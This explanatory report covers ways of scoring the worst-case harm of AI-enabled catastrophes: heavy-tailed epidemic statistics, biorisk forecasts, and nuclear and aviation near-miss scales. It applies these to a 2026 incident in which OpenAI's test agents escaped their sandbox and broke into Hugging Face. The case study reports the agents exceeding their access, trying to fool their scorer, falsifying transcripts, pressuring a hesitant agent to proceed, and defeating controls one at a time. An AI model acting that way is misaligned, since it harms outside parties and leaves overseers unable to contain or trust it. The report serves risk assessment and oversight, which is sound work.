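All these estimates assume a large event and calculate its cost. Analysts can also work from the bottom up, multiplying the chances of each step as CARMA's assessors do. SaferAI, the non-profit that graded the companies' safety frameworks, has built nine such models of AI-aided cyberattacks. The yearly loss in each model is the number of attackers, times the attempts each one makes, times the chance that an attempt gets through every stage, times the damage from a success.

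SaferAI's analysts first estimated every factor for attackers without AI. They then asked experts how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve security test problems up to a given difficulty. Only one of the nine risk models uses a full set of human estimates. It describes a criminal group that holds a small company's data to ransom, and it took nine experts, eight weeks and $10,000. The estimated damage and the uncertainty both rose with the AI's ability.

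Splitting an attack into stages shows readers where the risk comes from. If most attacks fail at one stage, defenders can spend their money there. But small errors in the same direction compound. If an attack has eight stages and each has a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds an average of once in 256 attempts. If experts estimate 60% for every stage instead, they will get about one in 60, more than four times the true rate.

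Critics of the method argue that experts would do better to estimate the yearly damage directly, especially if they know the AI model well and not just its test scores. Multiplying fixed factors leaves out how people react. More attackers join in when an attack is profitable, defenders spend more once they lose money, and a government may step in if the damage becomes extreme. An expert who gives one overall figure can allow for all of this, at least in principle.

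SaferAI defends its approach by arguing that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad one may be picturing different events. It cites older research in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, though none of it was about AI. The critics have a good partial reply, which is that experts who agree about every stage but disagree about the total must disagree about the model that connects the stages. The calculation hides that disagreement by using the model its designers chose.

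Relying on direct judgement alone is risky. In Halstead and Righetti's survey, the same experts' answers implied $2.4 billion or $15 billion a year, depending on the question. Asking both ways at least exposes such gaps. SaferAI plans to do this in future and use the overall judgements to check its detailed models.

A worst-case impact score measures the harm from a successful attack, so it depends only on the last factor in the bottom-up model, the damage. The other factors, the number of attackers and their chances at each stage, determine how likely a success is. An analyst should break the damage into parts, such as the number of computers affected, the days each is out of use and the loss per day.

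The critics' objection also applies to these factors, because they affect one another. CyRiM expects companies to wait for new computers and technicians because so many others need them at once, and it allows a year for servicing all the infected machines. Maersk rebuilt its network in ten days, but few other large companies were rebuilding theirs at the time. If 30 million computers failed together, most of their owners would probably need longer.

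## Estimating the worst case of an engineered pandemic

Halstead and Righetti had only two large computer worms to work from, whereas epidemics have a much longer record. The Black Death, the deadliest natural epidemic, killed roughly 140 million people, but an analyst can't simply use that figure as the worst case of an engineered pandemic. Epidemic deaths have a heavy tail, and in heavy-tailed data the largest loss so far is a poor guide to the largest possible one.

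### How far a heavy tail can reach

In the Pareto distribution, a simple model of a heavy tail, the chance that a loss X is larger than x is

P(X > x) = x<sup>−a</sup>

for losses of at least 1. The unit could be a thousand deaths or a million dollars. The smaller the exponent a, the more slowly large losses become rare. To find the 99th percentile, the size that only 1 loss in 100 exceeds, set x<sup>−a</sup> equal to 1/100, which gives x = 100<sup>1/a</sup>.

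| Exponent a | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | about 32 | 2 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | infinite |

None of the three rows has a maximum, so the worst-case score depends on the assessor's cutoff for plausibility. An assessor who treats anything rarer than 1 in 100 as implausible would score the threat in the bottom row at 10,000. A cutoff of 1 in 1,000 would raise the score for the same threat to a million.

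Past losses don't reveal the worst case. If losses follow a power law with tail exponent a, a loss that breaks the record has an even chance of being at least 2<sup>1/a</sup> times the old record. That factor is about 1.4 if a is 2, but 4 if a is 0.5, so planners who prepare for a repeat of the worst event so far could be preparing for far too small a loss.

Epidemics could plausibly produce this pattern because they grow by multiplication. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020), the growth rate varies only modestly while the death toll varies enormously. Suppose the toll is e<sup>G</sup>, where G measures total growth, and the chance that G exceeds g is e<sup>−ag</sup>. The toll exceeds x when G exceeds ln x, and the chance of that is x<sup>−a</sup>, the Pareto formula again.

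### Twenty-five centuries of epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) measures how heavy the tail is using a list of 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. The Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza account for nearly three quarters of the deaths on the list.

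Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve only to the epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, about a third of those in their data. This approach comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that Dutch engineers have used to decide how high to build dykes. The fitted tail parameter ξ was 1.62, so the exponent a, which equals 1/ξ, is about 0.62. If the curve holds beyond the data, half of all epidemics deadlier than the Black Death would kill more than about 400 million people. The estimate is imprecise, since exponents from 0.47 to 0.91 are all within one standard error.

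An exponent below 1 implies an infinite average, which is impossible because the world's population is finite. Cirillo and Taleb therefore capped the toll at 7.7 billion, the world's population in 2020. They stretched the scale so that 7.7 billion moved to infinity, fitted the curve to the stretched numbers, and converted the results back. The stretch hardly affects any real epidemic, and Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, calculated that it changes even the Black Death's toll by less than 1%. The cap makes the average finite, but the data contain almost no information about how the odds fall between the Black Death's toll and 7.7 billion.

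With the cap in place, Cirillo and Taleb report that epidemics above 200,000 deaths should kill an average of 20.1 million people, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. Their parameters seem to imply an average of about 57 million for this group, and roughly 20 million for all epidemics above 1,000 deaths. If the curve is right, the historical average is too low under either estimate for the larger epidemics.

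Historical death tolls are often guesses, so Cirillo and Taleb also made 10,000 altered copies of their data, changing each toll at random by up to 20%. In another 10,000 copies, they left out between one and seven epidemics. The fitted exponent stayed below 1. This is good evidence that no single bad figure produced the result, but these tests wouldn't reveal a bias across the whole list.

### Another curve through the same deaths

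Corral thinks the list of epidemics may well be skewed. It contains only the Black Death between the end of a Japanese smallpox epidemic in 737 and 1485, but has 11 entries from 2008 onwards. Corral easily found ten more Spanish epidemics with over 10,000 deaths each, and he expects other countries to have as many. Leaving out known epidemics at random can't correct for missing ones, particularly if historians mostly forgot the small ones. When he kept only the 50 epidemics from 1485 to 2000, a period that excludes the Black Death, he got much the same curve, though he suspects this shorter list is just as incomplete.

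Corral's main objection is that a power law, the type of curve in the Pareto formula, isn't the only one that fits the data. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve, and the odds of extreme tolls eventually fall faster than under any power law. Corral's log-normal curve fitted all 72 epidemics, while his power law fitted only those with more than about 33,000 deaths. When he ran Cirillo and Taleb's tests on simulated log-normal epidemics, the results looked just like those from the real data.

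The exponent also rose with the minimum death toll Corral used. It was 0.34 for epidemics with more than 33,000 deaths, 0.45 for those with more than 360,000, and above 1 for the very largest. A true power law should give about the same exponent at any minimum, while a log-normal produces this kind of rise. A formal test favored the power law for the 21 deadliest epidemics, but it usually also did so for the largest epidemics in data he simulated from a log-normal.

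The choice of curve matters less for a worst-case score than one might expect. These are the tolls that the two published fits imply for epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths:

| Exceeded by | Cirillo and Taleb's capped power law | Corral's log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 epidemic in 10 | 4.9 million | 4.9 million |
| 1 in 100 | 220 million | 190 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.4 billion | 2.8 billion |

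Switching curves changes the bottom row by a factor of two, while moving the cutoff from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the toll by at least 15. Seventy-two epidemics are too few to show what happens once in a thousand, so the bottom row comes almost entirely from the formulas.

Averages are more sensitive to the choice between a log-normal and a power law. As a mathematical exercise, Corral estimated Covid-19's expected death toll, given that it had already killed a million people. The 18 epidemics on the list that reached a million deaths killed an average of 21 million. His log-normal gave an expected toll of 109 million, and an uncapped power law with an exponent below 1 gave an infinite one. He accepts that the power law is more cautious for planning, and that a log-normal tail can still mean enormous risks.

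### Deaths per year since 1600

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) avoided the population cap by measuring an epidemic's "intensity", its deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They compiled 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with known death tolls and durations, and found a power-law tail with an exponent of 0.71.

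Their fitted distribution implies that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should now occur about once every 880 years. One ten times as intense, which would kill about 460 million people a year today, would be only about five times rarer. The first published version gave 400 years instead of 880, but the researchers later found an error in their code, and the journal printed *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). The corrected article's summary box still gives the old figure of 38% for the chance of living through a pandemic like Covid-19, but its main text now gives 17%.

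Intensity also can't replace a death toll in a worst-case score. A pandemic that kills 80 million people in one year has 20 times the intensity of one that kills 80 million over 20 years, even though the death toll is the same.

Marani and colleagues excluded epidemics after 1945 and any that ended because of vaccines or effective treatments, so that the data would show how diseases behave without them. They then combined the severity of those older epidemics with the number of outbreaks recorded from 2000 to 2019. The result describes modern outbreaks in a world without modern medicine. This is close to a non-containment assumption, which makes it useful for an impact score but too pessimistic as a forecast. They also assume that the distribution of intensities has stayed the same for four centuries and only the number of epidemics has changed. Corral's warning also applies, since a curve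 that falls faster for the largest epidemics might fit much of the same record and make the worst epidemics rarer.

### When the tail decides the average

As with the hospital worm, a very unlikely outcome can account for most of the expected loss. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) makes this argument about climate change. Its starting point is that analysts can't learn the odds of an extreme event from experience that doesn't include one. They are therefore uncertain about the odds themselves, and that uncertainty makes the tail of the distribution heavier. Suppose an analyst's best guess is that a disaster has a 1 in a million chance of happening, but there is a 10% chance that the analyst has misunderstood the problem and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the best guess.

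Weitzman adds that a loss hurts more the less people have left. In his model, the harm grows so fast as consumption approaches zero that the expected loss becomes infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. An analyst can ignore outcomes beyond some point and still get nearly the right answer only if the tail is thin. To get a finite answer with a heavy tail, Weitzman has to add something like a value of a statistical life for all of civilization, and the result then depends on that value. The dollar scores for extinction have the same weakness. His definition of a heavy tail includes the log-normal, so using Corral's curve wouldn't remove the problem.

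Capping the number of deaths counted for any one epidemic can greatly lower the estimated average. Under Cirillo and Taleb's parameters, epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths kill an average of 57 million people. A cap of 1 billion deaths per epidemic would lower that average to 28 million. A cap of 100 million, which is below the toll of the Black Death, would lower it to 11 million.

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that a heavy tail isn't enough to produce Weitzman's result. The tail must be very heavy, or people must dislike losses very strongly. In his model, the chance of very low consumption c is proportional to c<sup>k</sup>, and the harm grows as c<sup>1−α</sup>, where α measures how strongly people dislike losses. The expected harm is finite if k + 2 is greater than α. For example, it is finite with k =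 1.5 and α = 2.5, but infinite with k = 1 and α = 3.5.

Nordhaus finds the assumption about harm unrealistic. It implies that society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even 1 in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. Societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive. He also points out that the worst outcomes shouldn't affect a decision if no available policy could prevent them.

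Nordhaus's more useful contribution is a test of whether the tail matters. Suppose a building code that considers only earthquakes with at least a 1% yearly chance bans construction within 100 metres of a fault. Officials can repeat the analysis with a cutoff of 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. If the distance stays near 100 metres, they can ignore the tail. If it rises but levels off, the tail matters but the analysis still works, which Nordhaus calls weak tail dominance. If it keeps rising without limit, to 200, 400, 1,000 metres and beyond, there is no best policy. He calls this strong tail dominance and concluded that nobody had yet found a real case of it.

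By that test, expected deaths from epidemics show weak tail dominance. The average more than doubles when the limit rises from 100 million to a billion, and doubles again by 7.7 billion, but it stops there because deaths can't exceed the world's population. If an analyst replaces deaths with a measure of harm that has no upper limit, the average no longer has to stop rising. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the theorem, and Nordhaus's criticism does little to weaken those ideas. An assessor can apply the same test to a worst-case score by reporting it at two or three cutoffs, so that readers can see whether it levels off.

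### What an engineered origin changes

None of the 72 epidemics on Cirillo and Taleb's list came from an engineered pathogen. An attacker may want as many deaths as possible, which nobody intends in a natural epidemic, but the attacker may also fail. The historical curve could therefore be too high or too low for an engineered pandemic. Corral considers old epidemics a weak guide even to new natural ones, because diseases now spread differently and people have better ways to contain them.

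People were also fighting most of the epidemics in the record in some way. Corral shows how this could affect death tolls with a simple model in which each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below 1, the outbreak stays small. If R is above 1, the outbreak either dies out early by luck or keeps growing until something stops it. Death tolls follow a power law, with an exponent of 0.5, only when R is exactly 1. But people take precautions when deaths mount, which pushes R down towards 1, so containment itself could produce a heavy tail. Corral calls the model highly idealized, and measures that vary between countries would change the exponent. If he is even partly right, though, an analyst can't use past deaths to estimate the toll of a pandemic that nobody fights.

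Marani and colleagues cite modelling suggesting that, without lockdowns, contact tracing and quarantine, Covid-19 would have killed up to eight times as many people in some countries. A worst-case impact score for an engineered pandemic could therefore be eight times higher without those measures than with them, even for the same pathogen. The Covid-19 Inquiry's criticism of British planners is a good reason to publish both figures.

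A more transparent method is to calculate the death toll from rates of illness and death, as the British register does. In a world of 8 billion people, the register's rates give 100 million deaths. About one epidemic in 60 exceeds that total on both Cirillo and Taleb's curve and Corral's, so the estimate is severe but well below the most extreme results. An assessor who thinks an engineered disease could be deadlier can change either rate, and readers can see which one changed and dispute it, which they can't do with an exponent. Experts must still judge what the rates would be for a disease that has never existed.

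### Forecasts with a threshold of 100,000 deaths

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute worded the question to ask about the year 2028. The median expert put the yearly chance at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI models reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

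The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked forecasters a similar question and found a wide range of opinion. The threshold had changed to at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. These two amounts are equivalent at $10 million per death, unlike those in the MIT survey. But an outbreak that killed few people could now qualify through economic damage alone, so forecasters shouldn't treat answers to the two questions as a trend.

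A threshold of 100,000 deaths is far higher than those in the American state laws and OpenAI's framework, but it is still nowhere near the worst case. An epidemic with 100,001 deaths and one with a billion both count as a yes, and the forecast doesn't separate them. If the tolls above the threshold follow a Pareto distribution, the median expert's 1.5% is compatible with very different odds of 100 million deaths:

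| Exponent a | Share of qualifying epidemics above 100 million deaths | Yearly chance of such an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in a million | 1 in 67 million |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 2,100 |

All three rows use the same forecast, but a pandemic with 100 million deaths would meet the British register's usual cutoff of 1 in 100,000 a year only in the lower two. The 1.5% firmly establishes only that expected deaths are at least 1,500 a year.

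Converting the probability of a pandemic into an expected loss requires an assumption about how many people it would kill. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a GovAI report, estimates that if AI gave more people the relevant skills, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. It equates this with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. The report's full text gives slightly different figures, a rise from 0.15% to 1.0% and 12,000 additional deaths. Dividing the deaths by the increase in probability gives an average of 1.4 million to 2 million deaths per epidemic. If the average were 100 million instead, a rise of half a percentage point would mean 500,000 expected deaths a year. The report describes all its forecasts as highly uncertain.

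Forecasters disagree much more about the chance that an engineered pathogen causes human extinction than about the chance that one kills a tenth of humanity. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares the answers of biorisk experts and superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament. The experts expected more bioweapon attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than the superforecasters did, but fewer with at least 100,000. The median estimate for an engineered pathogen killing about a tenth of humanity was 3% among the experts and 0.8% among the superforecasters, less than a fourfold difference. For extinction, the medians were 1% and 0.01%, a hundredfold difference.

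These medians imply that the experts expected roughly one in three such catastrophes to end in extinction, while the superforecasters expected roughly one in 80 to. If we count extinction as ten times as many deaths as the catastrophe, the Pareto exponent is about 0.5 for the experts and about 1.9 for the superforecasters. At a cutoff of 1 in 1,000, exponents of 0.5 and 2 give worst plausible outcomes that differ by a factor of more than 30,000.

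## The Hugging Face incident: scoring what could have happened

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and datasets. The incident was serious but did little lasting damage. Both companies have published detailed records, but an assessor still has to decide how much worse it could have become.

### What the agents did and what stopped them

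OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off to show the models' full abilities. The agents escaped their isolated test environment and used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated the incident while working at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

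Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could fool it, whereas Hugging Face believed they wanted to steal the test's answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

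They gained far more access than they needed. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for cloud services and the company's internal messaging.

The known damage was much smaller. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the tests, according to a Hugging Face timeline quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, and said it had checked its published software and found it clean. The company still had to rebuild machines and replace credentials.

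Two things ended the attack. Many agents' runs stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring, cut off the remaining access on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network only on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

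The incident ranks very low by realised harm. Nobody died, and if the whole clean-up cost $20 million (an invented figure), that would be 2% of the $1 billion threshold in the American state laws and would score 1 out of 6 on CARMA's scale. The incident could rank much higher if scored by potential harm, and two older industries have methods for working out how much higher.

### The nuclear method: count the safety layers left

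The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates events from 0 to 7. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) coordinated its development. The IAEA document *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* classes levels 1 to 3 as incidents and levels 4 to 7 as accidents, with severity rising about tenfold per level. Level 0 is a deviation with no safety significance, level 3 is a serious incident and level 7 is a major accident.

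Raters consider harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside a facility, and "defence in depth", the successive safety layers that prevent an accident. An event gets the highest of the three ratings, according to Energy Encyclopedia's *INES Scale*. The defence-in-depth rating allows an event that released no radiation to score above zero.

For such an event, the rater takes three steps:

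1. Identify the maximum potential consequences, which means the level the event would have reached if every safety layer had failed.
2. Count the safety layers that remained, and look up the basic rating.
3. Consider whether other factors, such as a shared cause of several failures or a poor safety culture, justify raising the rating by one level.

The current user's manual, IAEA (2009), gives these basic ratings for facilities other than operating power reactors:

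| Safety layers left | Maximum consequences at levels 5–7 | At levels 3–4 | At levels 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 or 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A near miss can't score above 3, however bad the accident it might have caused. This avoids the ceiling problem, because a near miss can never score higher than an actual accident.

The method works partly because the first step has a physical limit, since a facility can't release more radioactive material than it holds. Raters also have to check that the layers are independent. If two alarms depend on the same operator, they may count as only one layer.

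### The aviation method: judge the barriers

An airline has many more near misses than accidents and needs to decide which to investigate first. An industry working group developed Event Risk Classification between 2007 and 2010. It scores each near miss by the most credible outcome if the event had escalated into an accident, and by how effective the remaining barriers to that outcome were.

The matrix in ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance from the UN's civil aviation agency, turns the answers into a number from 1 to 2,500:

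| Most credible accident | Barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: aircraft lost, or three or more deaths | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major: one or two deaths, several serious injuries, or major damage | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident could have followed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Not effective" means that only luck or exceptional skill prevented the accident.

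In an example from the ARMS Working Group (2008), an aircraft with 110 passengers almost runs off the end of the runway because of a maintenance error. The actual harm is a few blown tyres. If the most credible accident is a slow overrun with several serious injuries, and the barriers are minimal, the event scores 100. If the assessor instead imagines a fire that kills everyone on board, it scores 500.

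The aviation consultant Stuart Grimsey explains why the method uses the most credible outcome. He writes that people who look for the worst possible outcome generally settle on multiple deaths. Almost every event would then be scored in the top row, and the ceiling problem would return.

European aviation regulators restrict speculation further. Under EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*, assessors identify the most likely type of accident, then estimate the possible loss of life from the aircraft's size and how close it was to populated areas. An AI agent on the internet has no equivalent of aircraft size. The closest substitute may be the access it had already gained, which investigators can list.

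### Two ways to score the incident

Neither method was designed for AI, and ICAO warns that its own is meant only for aviation. The scores below are illustrations. An outage at one company counts as the mildest kind of accident in each table, and damage on the scale of a major computer worm counts as the most severe.

| | First set of assumptions | Second set of assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents might have done next | kept looking for clues about the test | turned to sabotage |
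| Outcome to score | a week-long outage and leaked data at Hugging Face | altered software reaches Hugging Face's users and does $100 billion of damage |
| Layers that count | code review, detection, and the end of the agents' runs | detection only |
| Barriers | effective | minimal |
| Nuclear method | 0 | 3 |
| Aviation method | 2 | 500 |

The facts are the same in both columns. The incident is either insignificant or as serious as a near miss can be under the nuclear method, and its two scores under the aviation method differ by a factor of 250.

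Changing only the assumption about the outcome raises the aviation score from 2 to 50, while changing only the assumption about the barriers raises it to 20. In the nuclear table, either change alone raises the rating from 0 to 1, and making both changes raises it to 3. If an assessor publishes only the final number, readers can't tell which assumption made the incident look serious.

The second set has some basis. On 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents changed a private Hugging Face code repository and proposed merging the change, which never became part of a release. If a reviewer stopped it, code review worked as a barrier. If the agents needed the proposal only to run their own code and then withdrew it, nobody knows whether a reviewer would have caught a more dangerous change.

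The end of the agents' runs is a similar case. A time limit that OpenAI had set as a safeguard would count as a layer, but a crash or a coincidence would not. Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish which of these ended the runs.

An assessor can easily invent worse outcomes. Schneier predicts that the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it still didn't know whose model was responsible, so a false accusation was possible. It is hard to call a war over five datasets the most credible outcome, even though an assessor could extend the scenario that far, as in the dam example at the start.

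### Where the evidence runs out

The difference between the two columns depends on questions the investigators didn't set out to answer. Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour and reasoning. The agreement excluded how well the safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. An assessor needs the first two to judge the barriers and the third to choose the outcome. The Decoder reported that METR had recommended that a full investigation examine whether agents would have gone further.

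Evidence about the agents' willingness to cause harm is mixed. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task and joined anyway, partly to help the other agents. OpenAI describes one agent that paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. The first set of assumptions depends on agents keeping their original aim, and this example suggests that other agents could change it.

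OpenAI also tested its normal safeguards and found that the instructions it uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. This is useful evidence about the risk from released products, but those safeguards were switched off in July, so they can't count as remaining barriers. The aviation method scores the event that happened, and ICAO (2021) explains that the score doesn't measure the risk of similar events in future.

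The records are imperfect. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so that the transcripts showed one command when the agent had run another. All the cases they found were small tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

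The public account also changed. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI later disclosed the limited use of four accounts on outside services. The nuclear scale allows for such changes. According to JAEA's *The International Nuclear Event Scale*, officials can issue a provisional rating when details are missing, then publish a final one and explain any difference.

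### Barriers against something that adapts

An AI agent can look for a way around a safety layer, unlike the heat, pressure, wear and human error that a nuclear safety layer has to withstand. The agent can try one method after another, remember what worked and tell other agents.

Suppose a system has three barriers, and each fails once in 100 independent challenges. An accident that requires all three to fail at once happens once in a million challenges. An agent that keeps its progress can instead get past the barriers one at a time, in about 100 attempts each, or 300 in total. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, so 300 attempts would not be many.

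OpenAI recommends several independent controls because agents would have to get past all of them "simultaneously". That is true only if the defenders notice when agents get past one control and undo that progress. Otherwise the agents can defeat the controls one at a time, as they did in July. Independence still helps because a single flaw doesn't defeat every control, but detection and a fast response matter more than the number of controls.

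Even taking away the agents' progress may not be enough. On 5 and 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI's security team closed the route the agents had been using, revoked their credentials and cleared the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new board. OpenAI had trained the main model while agents could use the earlier board and reach the internet, so the model may have learned behaviour that repairing the network could not undo.

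Barriers can also fail again after the attack appears to be over. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access at OpenAI. An assessor counting layers on 14 July would have included some that agents had already found a way through. A layer should probably count fully only if somebody has tested it against agents that had time to search for a way through and could share what they found.

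ICAO acknowledges a related weakness in its method, which assumes that accidents develop in a straight line from one event to the next. When hundreds of agents work on different routes, there is no single sequence of events along which to count the barriers.

### What companies have to report

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. None of this had harmed anybody outside the company, so each event would have scored zero on a scale based on realised harm.

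The aviation method is designed for such cases. ICAO lets an airline add up the scores of separate events to see whether risk is rising. If OpenAI had scored the events of May, June and early July at 20 each (an invented score), the total would have reached 60 before the attack began.

The law requires much less. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it covers involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers must report this even if it causes no harm, unless it happens in a test designed to elicit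 the deception.

Whether the July incident qualifies is debatable. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and the test was designed to elicit hacking but not escape. However, the agents mostly deceived an automated scorer rather than people. Lawyers would also have to decide whether the incident showed a "materially increased" catastrophic risk, the same question that separates the two columns of scores.

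The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A near miss has none of these results. The Code of Practice is broader in one respect, because it also requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach connected with their model within five days. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description much better than it fits the Act's definition, but the warnings in May and June might not.

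Neither set of rules includes a scale for potential harm. Gruetzemacher's three classes from 2026 are the nearest substitute among the AI scales discussed so far, but they rank incidents by the response each one justifies. The July incident would rank at or near the bottom, because the two companies stopped it without restricting anyone else's networks. That ranking doesn't show how close they came to needing a stronger response.

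### Who decides how bad it could have been

The main objection to scoring potential harm is that nobody can check the score afterwards, because it describes something that didn't happen. When a plane blows its tyres, somebody has to judge whether it could have run off the runway and killed people. Airlines can at least compare such judgements with a long record of accidents, but there is no similar record of AI agents that broke into a company and then sabotaged it.

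A score that nobody can check is also easy to push up or down. A security company may gain customers by describing a near miss as an escape from disaster, while a developer facing legal claims has reason to stress how little was lost. OpenAI's account supports both readings, since OpenAI describes the incident as a "warning shot" for the world but also as an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

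Independent investigators face pressures too. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls while drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but they report that, apart from what they note in the text, it removed nothing important to those conclusions.

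These are good reasons to publish the realised harm first and the potential harm separately, with the assumed outcome and every barrier listed beside it, but weaker reasons not to score potential harm at all. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June were also judging what might happen next, without an agreed method.

It would also help if someone other than the company involved chose the score, just as national authorities rate nuclear events. A regulator scoring this incident would need to test whether the agents would have gone further, and that may no longer be possible. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.
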